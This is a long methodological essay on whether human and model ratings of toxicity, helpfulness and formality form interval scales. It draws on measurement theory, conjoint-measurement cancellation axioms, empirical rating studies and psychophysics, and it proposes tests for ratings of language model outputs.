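Michell's reply, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), examines what psychometricians do when a model fails. In six textbooks, he found other possible causes discussed, such as a second underlying attribute, but not the possibility that the attribute isn't a quantity. He also argues that a good fit is weak evidence that an attribute is a quantity, because test developers discard questions that fit badly, and a model can fit even if the attribute has only an order. Michell once wrote a set of attitude statements with a purely ordinal structure, and people's responses fitted one item response model almost perfectly.

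He also argues that the information about distances comes entirely from the assumed shape of the random variation in people's answers. If answers depended on ability alone, a correct answer would show only that the person's ability was at least equal to the question's difficulty, which is a fact about order. Critics call this the Rasch paradox.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that a model that can fail is a kind of test, so the third premise is too sweeping. But a good fit supports the quantity hypothesis only if data from a merely ordinal attribute would probably have fitted worse, and Michell's attitude statements show that such data may fit just as well. A narrower premise still holds, which is that researchers seldom test predictions that separate quantity from order. Michell recommends doing this with checks called cancellation tests. Borsboom and Mellenbergh consider them useful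 but not decisive. A badly written question might lead the most able people to look for a more complicated answer than the intended one. They might then find it harder than a second question, while everyone else finds it easier than the second. In that case, the data would fail a cancellation test even if ability were a quantity.

### What Richter did for earthquakes

Larroulet Philippi disputes the fourth premise, that the steps differ in kind and so can't be compared. His strongest objection is that Michell's description doesn't even give independence an order. If independence is only a set of abilities, someone who can climb stairs but not dress is neither more nor less independent than someone who can dress but not climb stairs. The twelve abilities form an order only if everyone loses them in the same sequence.

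He also argues that researchers can suppose that one underlying attribute causes many different effects, and then look for evidence of it, without equating the attribute with those effects. His model is the measurement of earthquakes. Before 1935 seismologists graded earthquakes mainly by effects such as general panic, falling plaster and cracks in the ground, which differ in kind as much as climbing stairs and bathing do. Charles Richter proposed a single quantity, magnitude, and linked it to the largest swing an earthquake produces on a particular type of seismometer, corrected for distance. Richter's proposal could be tested because it implies that stations at different distances should assign an earthquake the same magnitude, and that the ratio between the swings from two earthquakes should be the same at every distance.

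The closest example in psychology is the Lexile programme for measuring reading ability, which predicts how hard a question is from sentence length and word rarity. Researchers can check whether easy and hard questions give a student the same ability score. Larroulet Philippi says only that the programme's claims are specific enough to test, not that it has succeeded.

He concludes that the quantity objection doesn't rule out measurement, but that anyone who claims to measure a psychological quantity still has to produce the evidence. That seems right. The fourth premise fails as a general argument because effects can change in kind even when a single quantity underlies them. The narrower version of the third premise remains a good reason not to assume that scores have equal intervals.

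For toxicity, a programme like Richter's might start from Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment as one likely to make someone leave a discussion. Researchers could suppose that toxicity is whatever drives readers away when the topic, audience and website are held fixed. If comment A multiplies the odds of leaving by a factor three times as large as comment B's on one forum, the same ratio should hold on other forums. If the ratio varied widely without explanation, that would count against the proposal.

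### Rudeness, insults and threats

Calling someone's question stupid is rude, calling the person stupid is an insult, and telling them you know where they live is a threat. The step from rudeness to insult adds an attack on the person's worth, and the step from insult to threat adds the prospect of harm. If toxicity consists of features like these, the two steps are of different kinds, and it makes no sense to ask which is larger.

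But a list of features wouldn't put texts in order either. "It would be a shame if something happened to your shop" is a threat with no rudeness or insult. A crude insult has offensive features that this threat lacks, and the threat has one that the insult lacks, so the features alone don't rank them. Most people would still call the threat worse. They must be comparing the texts on something else, perhaps the harm they expect each to cause. Rudeness, insult and threat might then differ in kind but share a quantity, as ice, water and steam all have a temperature.

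This doesn't show that expected harm has amounts either. It also changes what the score measures, because an insult between friends may do no harm and a polite threat may do a lot. Scoring insults and threats separately would avoid comparing them, and equal steps are more plausible within each category, but a developer who wants one number for toxicity has to say what the two have in common.

### Helpfulness as several attributes

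Helpfulness has a different problem, because an answer can be better in one respect and worse in another. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) call a concept multidimensional if how far it applies depends on several dimensions. For example, how democratic a country is depends on its elections, turnout, civil liberties and the independence of its courts. The helpfulness of an answer depends at least on its correctness, completeness and tone.

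The dimensions may have different scale types. The share of an answer's claims that are correct is a proportion, while tone may have only an order. Suppose an evaluator rates tone from 1 to 3 and calculates helpfulness as ten times the share of correct claims plus the tone rating. Recoding the top tone rating from 3 to 5 preserves the order of tones but reverses the result:

| Answer | Correct claims | Tone | Helpfulness, tone rated 1, 2, 3 | Helpfulness, tone rated 1, 2, 5 |
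|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | middle | 9 + 2 = 11 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| Q | 70% | top | 7 + 3 = 10 | 7 + 5 = 12 |

When an attribute has a single order, recoding its scores in a way that preserves that order can reverse which of two averages is higher, but it can't change which of two answers ranks higher. Here the recoding also changes which answer ranks higher.

Hedden and Nebel discuss Anna Khmelnitskaya's theorem that no rule for combining dimensions of different scale types satisfies a set of plausible conditions. One condition is that the ranking depends only on the alternatives' scores on each dimension. Hedden and Nebel think the theorem relies on too strict a view of how scale types limit the ways of combining dimensions. They conclude that overall comparisons remain possible, but they don't recommend a method. An overall order of helpfulness may therefore exist, but someone has to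 decide how much tone matters relative to correctness.

It is also possible that some answers have no order. Suppose one answer counts as more helpful than another only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Then a correct but curt answer and a friendly but mistaken one are incomparable, meaning that neither is more helpful and they aren't equally helpful either. Suppose instead that the more helpful answer is the one that wins on most dimensions. Three answers can then form a cycle:

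| Dimension | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | X | Y | Z |
| Completeness | Y | Z | X |
| Tone | Z | X | Y |

Output X beats output Y on correctness and tone, Y beats output Z on correctness and completeness, and Z beats X on completeness and tone. No set of scores can represent this result, because X's score would have to be higher than itself.

Researchers can look for such structures by asking raters to compare answers overall and on each dimension. If a rater says that neither P nor Q is more helpful, the two may be tied or incomparable. To find out which, researchers can correct a small but obvious mistake in P. If P and Q were tied, the rater should find the corrected P more helpful than Q. If the rater prefers the corrected P to the original but still can't choose between it and Q, then P and Q were probably incomparable.

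| Structure | Expected pattern of judgements |
|---|---|
| A single dimension | Correctness, completeness and tone all give the same order; overall choices contain no cycles; an obvious improvement breaks a tie |
| Several dimensions with fixed weights | The dimensions give different orders; each rater's overall choices contain no cycles; an obvious improvement breaks a tie |
| Incomparability | The dimensions give different orders; some ties remain after an obvious improvement |

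Raters sometimes choose carelessly, so a cycle or a persistent tie is informative only if it recurs when the same person judges the answers again. Disagreement between raters doesn't show that the answers are incomparable, since one rater may care more about tone than another. Even judgments that fit a single dimension show only that there is an order, not that there are amounts.

### Formality, conciseness and counting words

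Since we can count words, we might hope to avoid these problems by calculating a score from the text. Francis Heylighen and Jean-Marc Dewaele did this for formality in 1999. They reasoned that formal language depends less on context, so it should contain more nouns and fewer words like "I" or "that", whose meaning depends on the situation. Their F-score (unrelated to the F1 used for classifiers) is

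F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

where each term is a percentage of the words in the text.

Pavlick and Tetreault (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, instead asked people how formal they found sentences from four genres. Their ratings, from −3 to 3, are available in the dataset *pavlick formality scores*. The sentence "Tang was employed at private-equity firm Friedman Fleischer & Lowe" has an average rating of −0.6. If "&" counts as a word, 70% of its words are of the formal types and 20% are verbs, so its F-score is 75. A longer sentence beginning "She told Price she wanted to join the Police Explorers" has an average rating of 0. It has 60% formal words and 32% pronouns and verbs, so its F-score is 64. The index and the raters therefore rank the two sentences in opposite orders.

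One such pair doesn't discredit the index, which is unreliable for single sentences according to Lahiri (2015), in *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature*. But problems also arise with longer texts, and Lahiri cites a study in which diary entries and the comments on them had the same F-score. The F-score is a quantity, because it is calculated from counts of certain types of words, but those counts don't show whether ten more points always add the same amount of formality.

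People rate formality itself, but the order their ratings give is partly unstable. In two experiments, Lahiri had crowdworkers rate 7,032 sentences from 1 to 7. The rank correlation between the two sets of average ratings was 0.68 overall but only 0.35 for news sentences. If news sentences are similar in formality, random variation affects their order more, which would explain some of the drop. Formality may also have several dimensions that raters weigh differently. Heylighen and Dewaele distinguished "deep" formality, which avoids ambiguity, from "surface" formality, which is stylistic. Lahiri mentions the sentence "For all the stars in the sky, I do not care", whose words are formal although the sentence as a whole is not.

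*Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality* (2011) describes a formality continuum on which adding context can always make a sentence more formal. Such an endless series need not have equal steps. Replacing "she" with a name and replacing "yesterday" with a date both add context, but we have no basis for saying which adds more formality.

Conciseness is a useful contrast because it depends partly on word count, which has definite amounts. A 200-word answer is exactly twice as long as a 100-word answer. But the shorter of two answers isn't always the more concise one, since a 300-word summary of a treaty may be concise while a 60-word reply to a yes-or-no question may be long-winded. Equal differences in word count also needn't be equal differences in conciseness. Removing 50 words of repetition makes an answer more concise, but removing 50 words that the reader needs makes it incomplete.

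### Defining the attribute by its score

The remaining way to resist the objection is to reject its first premise, that equal intervals require comparable differences in the attribute. On the operationalist view, the procedure that produces a score defines what the score measures, so toxicity is whatever a certain classifier returns. Many psychologists have accepted a definition of measurement that leads toward this view. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, surveyed 44 books and found that 39 used some version of Stevens's definition, on which measurement is assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule. None asked whether the attribute has amounts. Von Kries allowed that sensations could be made measurable by a convention about which differences are equal, but he added that any dispute about whether sensation grows with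 the logarithm of the stimulus would then be about words.

Operationalism is consistent and, for many purposes, harmless. A statement like "The average score fell from 0.4 to 0.3" is clear, and others can check it. But if the score defines toxicity, the score can't be wrong. When Perspective's scores changed between versions, an operationalist could not call the change an improvement or a mistake, because each version defines its own attribute. For the same reason, two classifiers that score a comment differently are measuring different attributes, and results from one can't be applied to the other without further evidence.

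Equal intervals also become trivial if a classifier's scores have them by definition, because the squares of those scores then have them too, as measures of a slightly different attribute. The definition gives no reason to care about one attribute more than the other. Developers usually want to know whether their model has become less toxic to the people who read its outputs, and they can't learn that from a score that is correct by definition.

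## Testing for equal intervals using order alone

Raters can't report the distance between two levels of toxicity, but they can say which of two gaps is larger. Enough of these answers can determine a set of scores, except for its zero and unit. The answers must also satisfy certain axioms, and there is no particular reason to expect that they will if the attribute has only an order. Michell accuses psychologists of neglecting to test these axioms.

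### Ordering the gaps

Suppose a rater orders five outputs from A, the least toxic, to E, the most toxic, and judges the four gaps between neighbours to be equal. The scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 represent these judgments, and so do 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Squaring the first set gives 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, which keeps the outputs in order but makes the gap from D to E seven times the gap from A to B, contradicting the rater's judgment that the gaps are equal. Only linear recodings of the scores preserve both the order and the equal gaps, even though the rater gave no numbers.

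Gaps are rarely equal, but a judgment that one is larger also rules out some scores. Measurement theorists call a set of objects with an ordering of the gaps between them a difference structure. Let ab ≿ cd mean that the gap from a up to b is at least as large as the gap from c up to d. If the axioms hold, there are scores ψ such that

ab ≿ cd if and only if ψ(b) − ψ(a) ≥ ψ(d) − ψ(c)

and any other scores with this property are a linear recoding of ψ. Junge and Reisenzein (2016), in *Metric scales for emotion measurement*, single out two axioms as central and testable. One requires a consistent order of gaps, so that if ab ≿ cd and cd ≿ ef, then ab ≿ ef. The other, monotonicity, requires neighbouring gaps to add up: if ef ≿ lm and fg ≿ mn, then eg ≿ ln.

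They test a stronger condition, the quadruple axiom, which states that if ab ≿ cd, then ac ≿ bd. For four outputs in ascending order, the gaps from a to c and from b to d both include the gap from b to c, so comparing them must give the same result as comparing the gap from a to b with the gap from c to d. A rater might break this rule if the steps differ in kind. If the four outputs are two rude remarks, an insult and a threat, the rater might compare some gaps by offensiveness and others by danger, which would make the answers inconsistent.

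### Ratings of fear and other attributes

*Empirical Tests of Scale Type for Individual Ratings* (Westermann, 1985) applied such tests to ordinary numerical ratings in eight studies with 114 students. Three studies were about fear, and the others were about the likeableness of personality traits, the attractiveness of jobs, trustworthiness and strength of belief. In the first study, nine students rated their fear of 160 objects and situations from 0 to 100, with instructions to make equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in fear. Westermann then used each student's ratings to pick pairs of gaps in fear, and the student judged which gap in each pair was larger.

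| Test | Material in the first study | Result needed to pass | Share of all 114 who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spacing | 20 pairs of gaps with equal rating differences | The gap higher on the scale is judged larger 8 to 12 times | 80% |
| Monotonicity | 3 sets of six items | At least one set obeys the axiom and none violates it | 67% |
| Consistency | 9 pairs of gaps with unequal rating differences | The gap with the larger rating difference is judged larger at least 7 times | More than 70% |

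Five of the nine students passed all three tests, as did 54 of the 114 students overall (47%). Westermann concludes that about half of the participants gave interval-scale ratings, and adds that the criteria were strict because they were meant to avoid accepting a bad scale, even if that meant rejecting good ones.

In the first two studies, a student with perfectly equal intervals had a 26% chance of failing the equal-spacing test by bad luck. If the same student judged unequal gaps correctly three times out of four, they also had a 40% chance of failing the consistency test. If the two tests are independent, 44% of such students would pass both, or 61% under the slightly different criteria of the other six studies. The monotonicity test would lower both figures, so a pass rate of 47% doesn't show that half of the students lacked an interval scale.

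Passing the equal-spacing test does not show that a student has an interval scale, because the test reliably detects only severe distortions. For example, a student might judge the gap higher on the scale to be larger 60% of the time when the ratings make the two gaps equal. That student's intervals are uneven, but with 20 judgments the student still has a 56% chance of passing.

### Separating bad axioms from careless answers

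An axiom allows no exceptions, but people make mistakes, especially when two gaps are nearly the same size. Earlier researchers often accepted an axiom if no more than about 10% of answers broke it. This threshold penalises careless raters even if their underlying scale is sound.

Junge and Reisenzein instead compared each person's answers with simulated ones. In three studies, 110 students judged pleasantness, disgust, surprise, amusement, relief and disappointment. For disgust, each of 37 students compared all 66 pairs of twelve pictures, choosing the more disgusting picture and rating the difference from "just barely more" to "extremely more". A statistical model estimated each student's latent scores and error rate from the order of these answers. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations of a person with the same scores and error rate who obeyed the quadruple axiom except for random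 errors. A student failed if fewer than 5% of the simulations did as badly.

The share of students who passed ranged from 71% for amusement to 97% for pleasantness and disappointment. Those who passed had obeyed the axiom in only 59% to 68% of test cases on average, depending on the emotion, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Most of them would have failed under the old 10% rule. But their simulated twins averaged only 62% to 68%, so careless answers could explain most of the violations.

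A test that allows for noise is also hard for a noisy rater to fail. All 39 students passed the simulation test for relief, although ten of them had obeyed the axiom less than half the time. Junge and Reisenzein reclassified those ten as failures. They argue that the test was probably powerful because it used several hundred cases per person in the first two studies. However, they did not calculate its power, and all the cases for one emotion came from the same 36 to 105 comparisons.

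The students had also rated each emotion directly. Among those who passed the quadruple test, an average of 64% gave direct ratings that weren't linear in their latent scores, even after allowing for noise. Low power can't explain these failures, since a test with low power fails too few people. The instrument's format also mattered. For disgust, 23% of students passed with a slider, but 57% passed when they placed all the pictures along a ruler and could rearrange them. If people judge model outputs in a similar way, graded comparisons are a better starting point for an interval scale than separate ratings.

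### Trading one factor against another

Some physical quantities can be measured by joining objects. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) gives the example of two lumps of clay, which together weigh the sum of their separate weights. Nobody can join two rude comments into one whose toxicity is the sum of theirs. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that joining isn't necessary if two factors jointly determine the attribute. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, needs only the order of the factors' combinations on that attribute.

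Suppose the toxicity of an output depends on the strength of its wording, w, and on its context, c. Write (w, c) ≿ (w′, c′) if the first combination is at least as toxic as the second, and ~ if they are equally toxic. If the order of the combinations meets four conditions, there are scores f for wording and g for context such that

(w, c) ≿ (w′, c′) if and only if f(w) + g(c) ≥ f(w′) + g(c′)

Wording, context and their joint effect are then all on interval scales with a common unit. Davison, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Multidimensional Model to Facilitate Within Person Comparison of Attributes*, list the conditions, which for toxicity are:

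| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Single cancellation | If one wording is more toxic than another in one context, it is more toxic in every context. The same goes for contexts across wordings. | (w₁, c₁) ≿ (w₂, c₁) if and only if (w₁, c₂) ≿ (w₂, c₂); (w₁, c₁) ≿ (w₁, c₂) if and only if (w₂, c₁) ≿ (w₂, c₂) |
| Double cancellation | Two trade-offs between wording and context settle a third. | If (w₂, c₁) ≿ (w₁, c₂) and (w₃, c₂) ≿ (w₂, c₃), then (w₃, c₁) ≿ (w₁, c₃) |
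| Solvability | Some change in wording exactly offsets any change in context, and the reverse. | For any w₁, c₁ and c₂ there is a w₂ such that (w₂, c₂) ~ (w₁, c₁); likewise for contexts |
| Archimedean condition | No difference is infinitely larger than another, so enough equal steps will pass any level. | If c₂ is worse than c₁ and (wₙ₊₁, c₁) ~ (wₙ, c₂) for n = 1, 2, 3, …, then for any wording w* some wₙ is stronger than w* |

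Double cancellation follows from addition. If toxicity is the sum of a wording score and a context score, its two premises say that

f(w₂) + g(c₁) ≥ f(w₁) + g(c₂)

f(w₃) + g(c₂) ≥ f(w₂) + g(c₃)

Add the left sides together and the right sides together. Both f(w₂) and g(c₂) now appear on each side and cancel, which gives the condition its name. What remains is

f(w₃) + g(c₁) ≥ f(w₁) + g(c₃)

### Nine insults

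Two imaginary raters rank nine combinations of wording and context from 1, the least toxic, to 9, the most toxic. The three wordings are "That was silly", "You're an idiot" and "You're worthless". The three contexts are banter between friends, an argument between strangers, and a reply to someone who has just described being bullied.

| Wording | Rater 1: friends | Rater 1: strangers | Rater 1: bullied person | Rater 2: friends | Rater 2: strangers | Rater 2: bullied person |
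|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silly | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Idiot | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Worthless | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Both raters rank "idiot" among friends as more toxic than "silly" among strangers (ranks 3 and 2), and "worthless" among strangers as more toxic than "idiot" said to the bullied person (ranks 8 and 7). By double cancellation, "worthless" among friends must then be more toxic than "silly" said to the bullied person. Rater 1 agrees, ranking them 6 and 5. Adding wording scores of 0, 2 and 5 to context scores of 0, 1 and 3.5 reproduces the order of all nine of rater 1's ranks.

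These ranks also contain information about the sizes of differences in toxicity. Starting from "silly" among strangers, moving to the bullied person raises toxicity more than changing the word to "idiot" does (rank 5 against rank 4). Starting from "idiot" among strangers, moving to the bullied person raises toxicity less than changing the word to "worthless" does (rank 7 against rank 8). If the effects of wording and context add, moving to the bullied person raises toxicity by the same amount in both cases, so the step from "idiot" to "worthless" must be larger than the step from "silly" to "idiot".

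The ranks don't show how much larger the step is. Wording scores of 0, 2 and 102.5 fit the ranks just as well if the context scores are 0, 1 and 101. More wordings and contexts would provide finer steps to compare against and narrow the range of possible scores. Solvability guarantees that a step of the right size always exists.

Rater 2 gives "worthless" among friends a 5 and "silly" to the bullied person a 6. Every row and column still rises, so single cancellation holds, but double cancellation fails, and no wording and context scores can add up to reproduce the ranking. Friends may take an extreme insult as an obvious joke, so that wording counts for less among them. In that case, toxicity could still have amounts, but the same change of wording would add different amounts in different contexts. Another possibility is that toxicity has no amounts. The two ranks are also neighbours, so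 rater 2 may simply have been careless. A violation becomes informative if it recurs with other insults and when the rater judges the same ones again.

A single table of this size is a weak test. Without ties, there are 42 ways to rank the nine combinations so that ranks rise along every row and column, and only 6 of them violate double cancellation. If all 42 were equally likely, one table would pass 86% of the time, and twenty independent tables would all pass less than 5% of the time.

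### Cancellation in test scores

In educational testing, the two factors are usually a person's ability and a question's difficulty, which together determine how often people answer correctly. Perline and colleagues applied this approach to the records of 490 released prisoners, replacing the questions with nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person had finished school. They grouped people by their number of favourable answers and worked out how common each fact was in each group. They then checked every three-by-three table within the results.

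Double cancellation failed in 690 of the 2,916 tables that could test it, or 24%. On an intelligence test taken by 1,094 Danish recruits, the figure was 11%. For comparison, Perline and colleagues cite an experiment on loudness in which it failed between 0.2% and 2.6% of the time. They could not calculate how many violations chance alone would produce. They also ran the check along the other diagonal, a version that data pass automatically if the rows and columns are in order. Only 3 of 4,558 tables failed it, so pooling the two versions makes the data look much better than they are.

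*Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) used a Bayesian method to allow for chance. The method draws thousands of three-by-three tables at random and estimates the range of values compatible with the cancellation axioms for each cell. A cell counts as a violation if the observed share of correct answers falls outside the 95% range. Domingue applied this method to a reading assessment that its developers had designed to have equal intervals. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* (Student and Read, 2025) reports that the violation rate was more than twice the rate in simulated data that satisfied the Rasch model, a probabilistic relative of additive conjoint measurement.

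A failed check need not have large practical consequences. Domingue's 2012 dissertation found that the resulting distortions of the scale had only small effects in simulated evaluations of schools and teaching programmes.

Domingue's simulations used 15,000 people. Student and Read tested the method with 250 and 1,000 people. They simulated 2,393 datasets, some of which satisfied the Rasch model. The others violated it because the questions differed in how sharply they separated more able from less able people. The results below are for questions of widely varying difficulty, and the violation shown is the more severe of the two they tried.

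| People | Questions | Violations if the model holds | Violations if it is broken | Overlap of the two distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.2% | 5.1% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 7.0% | 8.3% | 35% |
| 250 | 20 | 8.5% | 9.1% | 82% |
| 250 | 50 | 15.2% | 14.6% | 80% |

The violation rate depends on the number of people and questions, so a fixed limit such as 5% won't work. Student and Read recommend fitting the Rasch model to the real data, simulating 100 datasets from it, and rejecting equal intervals if the real data have more violations than, say, 95 of the 100. They report that this works quite consistently with 1,000 people but has little power with 250. With 250 people, good and bad data look almost the same, so a pass is very weak evidence of equal intervals.

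Every simulated person in this study had a numerical ability, including those in the datasets the check was supposed to reject. A rejection therefore shows only that the two factors don't combine by addition, not that the attribute lacks amounts.

### Conditions that no data can settle

Solvability and the Archimedean condition can't be tested with a finite set of outputs. Even if no wording in the study exactly offsets a change of context, one that nobody has written may do so. Junge and Reisenzein treat both conditions as plausible idealisations. Data can violate the cancellation axioms, but larger tables keep adding conditions beyond double cancellation, without end. Perline and colleagues note that data can pass single and double cancellation and still have no additive scores. *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2017) offers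 a method that tests the whole hierarchy of cancellation axioms at once and allows for uncertainty in the data.

The axioms can never be fully verified, but it would be unreasonable to reject equal intervals for that reason, since no finite set of observations verifies a general law in physics either. As with the fit of an item response model, passing the tests is evidence for equal intervals if a merely ordinal attribute would probably have failed them. Of the studies above, Student and Read's comes closest to meeting this condition, but even there the alternative was a different kind of quantity rather than a merely ordinal attribute.

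Even a pass supports equal intervals only once researchers have decided that the factors add rather than multiply. The course text *Measurement Theory* points out that the theory covers both cases. Logarithms turn products into sums, so any ranking that fits one rule also fits the other. Rater 1's wording scores of 0, 2 and 5 could be recoded as powers of two (1, 4 and 32) and multiplied by context scores recoded in the same way. The steps from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4 are equal on the additive scale, but on the multiplicative scale they run from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 16, which are steps of 3 and 12.

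Few researchers have adopted these tests. Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, describes four decades of theory and debate that had very little effect on mainstream practice.

### A design for model outputs

No published study appears to have tested these axioms on ratings of language model outputs. *Rating the Raters* (2026) builds scales from human and LLM ratings of hate speech with a Rasch model, so the equal intervals come from the model's assumptions. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) checks whether LLM judges can distinguish answers known to be correct from those known to be wrong. Without seeing the correct answer, the judges rated correct answers 3.91 on average and wrong answers 2.32, on a five-point scale. This supports placing correct answers above wrong ones, but it doesn't show that the points on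 the scale are equally spaced.

A conjoint test of toxicity would be feasible with four wordings and four contexts for each of ten topics. The informative comparisons pair an output that has the stronger wording with one that has the worse context. Each topic has 36 of these, so each rater would make 360 comparisons, which would take about 90 minutes at 15 seconds each. Researchers should choose the wordings and contexts in a pilot study so that the trade-offs are close. Otherwise the premises of double cancellation will seldom hold, as happened in 1,788 of the 4,704 tables in the parole data.

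The analysis should use all 16 three-by-three tables in each four-by-four grid together. If a rater prefers one side of a comparison 70% of the time, a majority of ten answers will identify that side about 85% of the time. A single cancellation test depends on three such majorities, and all three will be right only about 61% of the time. The researchers should also analyse each rater separately, because a majority vote among people with consistent but different scales can produce an inconsistent ranking.

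Before collecting data, researchers should simulate two kinds of rater with realistic error rates. One obeys the axioms, and the other discounts extreme wording among friends, as rater 2 did. If the planned analysis doesn't detect most raters of the second kind, the study needs more topics.

Researchers could test an existing 0-to-100 toxicity rating by repeating Westermann's equal-spacing test with more judgments. They would need about 260 judgments instead of 20 to have 90% power, at the 5% level, to detect a rater who finds the higher gap larger 60% of the time.

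A third option needs only yes-or-no labels. If 1,000 people each label the same 20 outputs as toxic or not, the two factors are the output's toxicity and the rater's threshold for calling something toxic. Domingue's free package *ConjointChecks* can then count the violations. Crowdsourced datasets such as Perspective's are unsuitable because only a few people label each comment.

Insults alone would be a better first case to test than toxicity as a whole. For helpfulness, researchers could vary the number of errors and the number of missing steps in an answer, and ask which of two answers is more helpful.

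## Asking people to judge magnitudes directly

Tests based on order alone can take hundreds of comparisons per person. A much quicker method would be to ask people how many times as toxic one text is as another, or to have them mark each text's toxicity on a line, and to use their answers directly as measurements. Psychologists have long asked such questions in psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a sensation depends on the physical intensity of its cause.

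### Fechner's steps and Stevens's ratios

Fechner built his scale without asking anyone for numbers. He started from just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a stimulus that people detect at least half the time. Ernst Heinrich Weber had found that such a change is often a constant fraction of the starting intensity. If listeners just notice a 10% rise in a sound's intensity, for instance, each noticeable step multiplies the intensity by 1.1. Fechner assumed that every step adds the same amount of sensation. Counting the steps up from the faintest detectable intensity, I₀, then gives

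ψ = c ln(I / I₀)

where ψ is the strength of the sensation, I is the intensity and c sets the unit.

Weber's fraction comes from experiments, but it is an assumption that just noticeable differences are equal steps in sensation. Von Kries, whom Larroulet Philippi quotes, compared equating two increments of sensation to asking what length equals a second of time. According to *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, Stevens also thought that just noticeable differences give only an ordinal scale.

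Stevens asked people for ratios instead. In his method, magnitude estimation, people first hear a reference sound and give it a number, such as 10. A sound that seems twice as loud then gets 20, and one that seems half as loud gets 5. When Stevens plotted such estimates against physical intensity, they followed a power law:

ψ = kIⁿ

The exponent n depends on the sense. Keller (2003), in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*, gives Stevens's values as ranging from 0.3 for loudness to 2.0 for the rate of a flashing light. With an exponent of 0.3, a sound has to be ten times as intense, or 10 decibels higher, to seem twice as loud. The two laws space the same four sounds differently:

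| Sound level | Intensity relative to the first sound | Fechner: noticeable steps above the first sound | Stevens: loudness relative to the first sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 50 dB | 10 | 24 | 2.0 |
| 60 dB | 100 | 48 | 4.0 |
| 70 dB | 1,000 | 72 | 7.9 |

On Fechner's scale the three gaps are equal, while on Stevens's each is twice as large as the one before. The sound halfway in loudness between the first and the last is 55 decibels for Fechner and about 62 for Stevens. Both scales put the sounds in the same order, and taking the logarithm of Stevens's loudness values gives equal steps like Fechner's. But taking logarithms isn't an admissible transformation of an interval scale, so at most one of the laws can have the intervals right.

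The power law's good fit doesn't prove Stevens right. Keller mentions the criticisms that the law may be an artefact of averaging across people and that a power function can fit almost any steadily rising or falling curve within measurement error.

### Ratings curve against magnitude estimates

In 1957 Stevens and Eugene Galanter compared magnitude estimates with category ratings, in which people sort stimuli into numbered categories, for a dozen attributes. For attributes such as loudness, brightness and duration, the ratings rose more and more slowly as the magnitude estimates increased. For example, four sounds might get magnitude estimates of 10, 20, 40 and 80 and average ratings of 1, 2.4, 4.3 and 7. The gap between the last two sounds would then be four times the gap between the first two in the estimates, but only about twice in the ratings. At most one of the two methods can therefore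 be linear in loudness.

Stevens thought the ratings were distorted because people can tell weak stimuli apart more easily and so make the lower categories narrower. Other psychologists blamed the magnitude estimates. To many people, the difference between 10 and 20 feels larger than that between 70 and 80, so they have to use larger and larger numerical steps to express equal steps in loudness, which stretches the top of the scale.

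Warren Torgerson suggested in 1961 that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli and report it as a ratio or a difference, depending on the question. If people could judge both relations, they should rank pairs of stimuli differently by ratio than by difference. For example, if four sounds have loudnesses of 1, 2, 4 and 7, the first two have the larger ratio (2 against 1.75), but the last two have the larger difference (3 against 1). In experiments on heaviness and loudness in the 1970s, Michael Birnbaum and colleagues found that people ranked the pairs in nearly the same order for both questions. So someone who says that one sound is "twice as loud" as another may be reporting a difference rather than a ratio.

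### Doubling, then tripling

In 1996 the psychologist Louis Narens showed that people's ratio judgments can be taken literally only if they meet two requirements. The first, commutativity, is that doubling the loudness of a sound and then tripling the result should lead to the same sound as tripling first and then doubling. The second, multiplicativity, is that doubling and then tripling should lead to the same sound as making it six times as loud in one step.

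A person can satisfy commutativity and fail multiplicativity. If "twice" makes a listener multiply loudness by 1.8 and "three times" makes them multiply it by 2.5, following the two instructions in either order multiplies it by 4.5. If "six times" makes the same listener multiply it by 5 instead of 4.5, multiplicativity fails. The listener uses the number words consistently but doesn't give them their usual values.

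Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) found roughly this pattern when they had people adjust the loudness of tones. *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, by Weskott and Fanselow, reports that commutativity held, but that doubling and then tripling the loudness produced a quieter tone than making it five times as loud in one step. Other researchers have since tested brightness, the size of circles and the duration of tones, and found that commutativity held for most people but multiplicativity often failed.

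*Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions* (Ellermeier and Kattner, 2026) reports the most recent test, in which 13 people made 240 adjustments each. Within a single sense, the order of doubling and tripling made a significant difference in only 2 of 26 tests. When people switched between senses, for example by making a sound twice as loud as a light was bright, order made a significant difference in 9 of 26. Each test used only 15 repetitions of each sequence, so it may have missed some effects of order. In a Bayesian analysis, commutativity (order making no difference) was at least three times as likely as a violation in 10 of the 26 tests within a sense and in 6 of the 26 across senses.

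In Narens's theory, commutativity implies that people judge sensations on an internal ratio scale, but it doesn't show which intervals are equal. Suppose a listener takes "twice" to mean "two steps louder" and "three times" to mean "three steps louder". Following both instructions, in either order, raises the sound five steps, so commutativity holds for a listener who adds as well as for one who multiplies. A logarithm turns the multiplying into adding, and the same recoding separates Stevens's law from Fechner's.

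### One rude reply in two different batches

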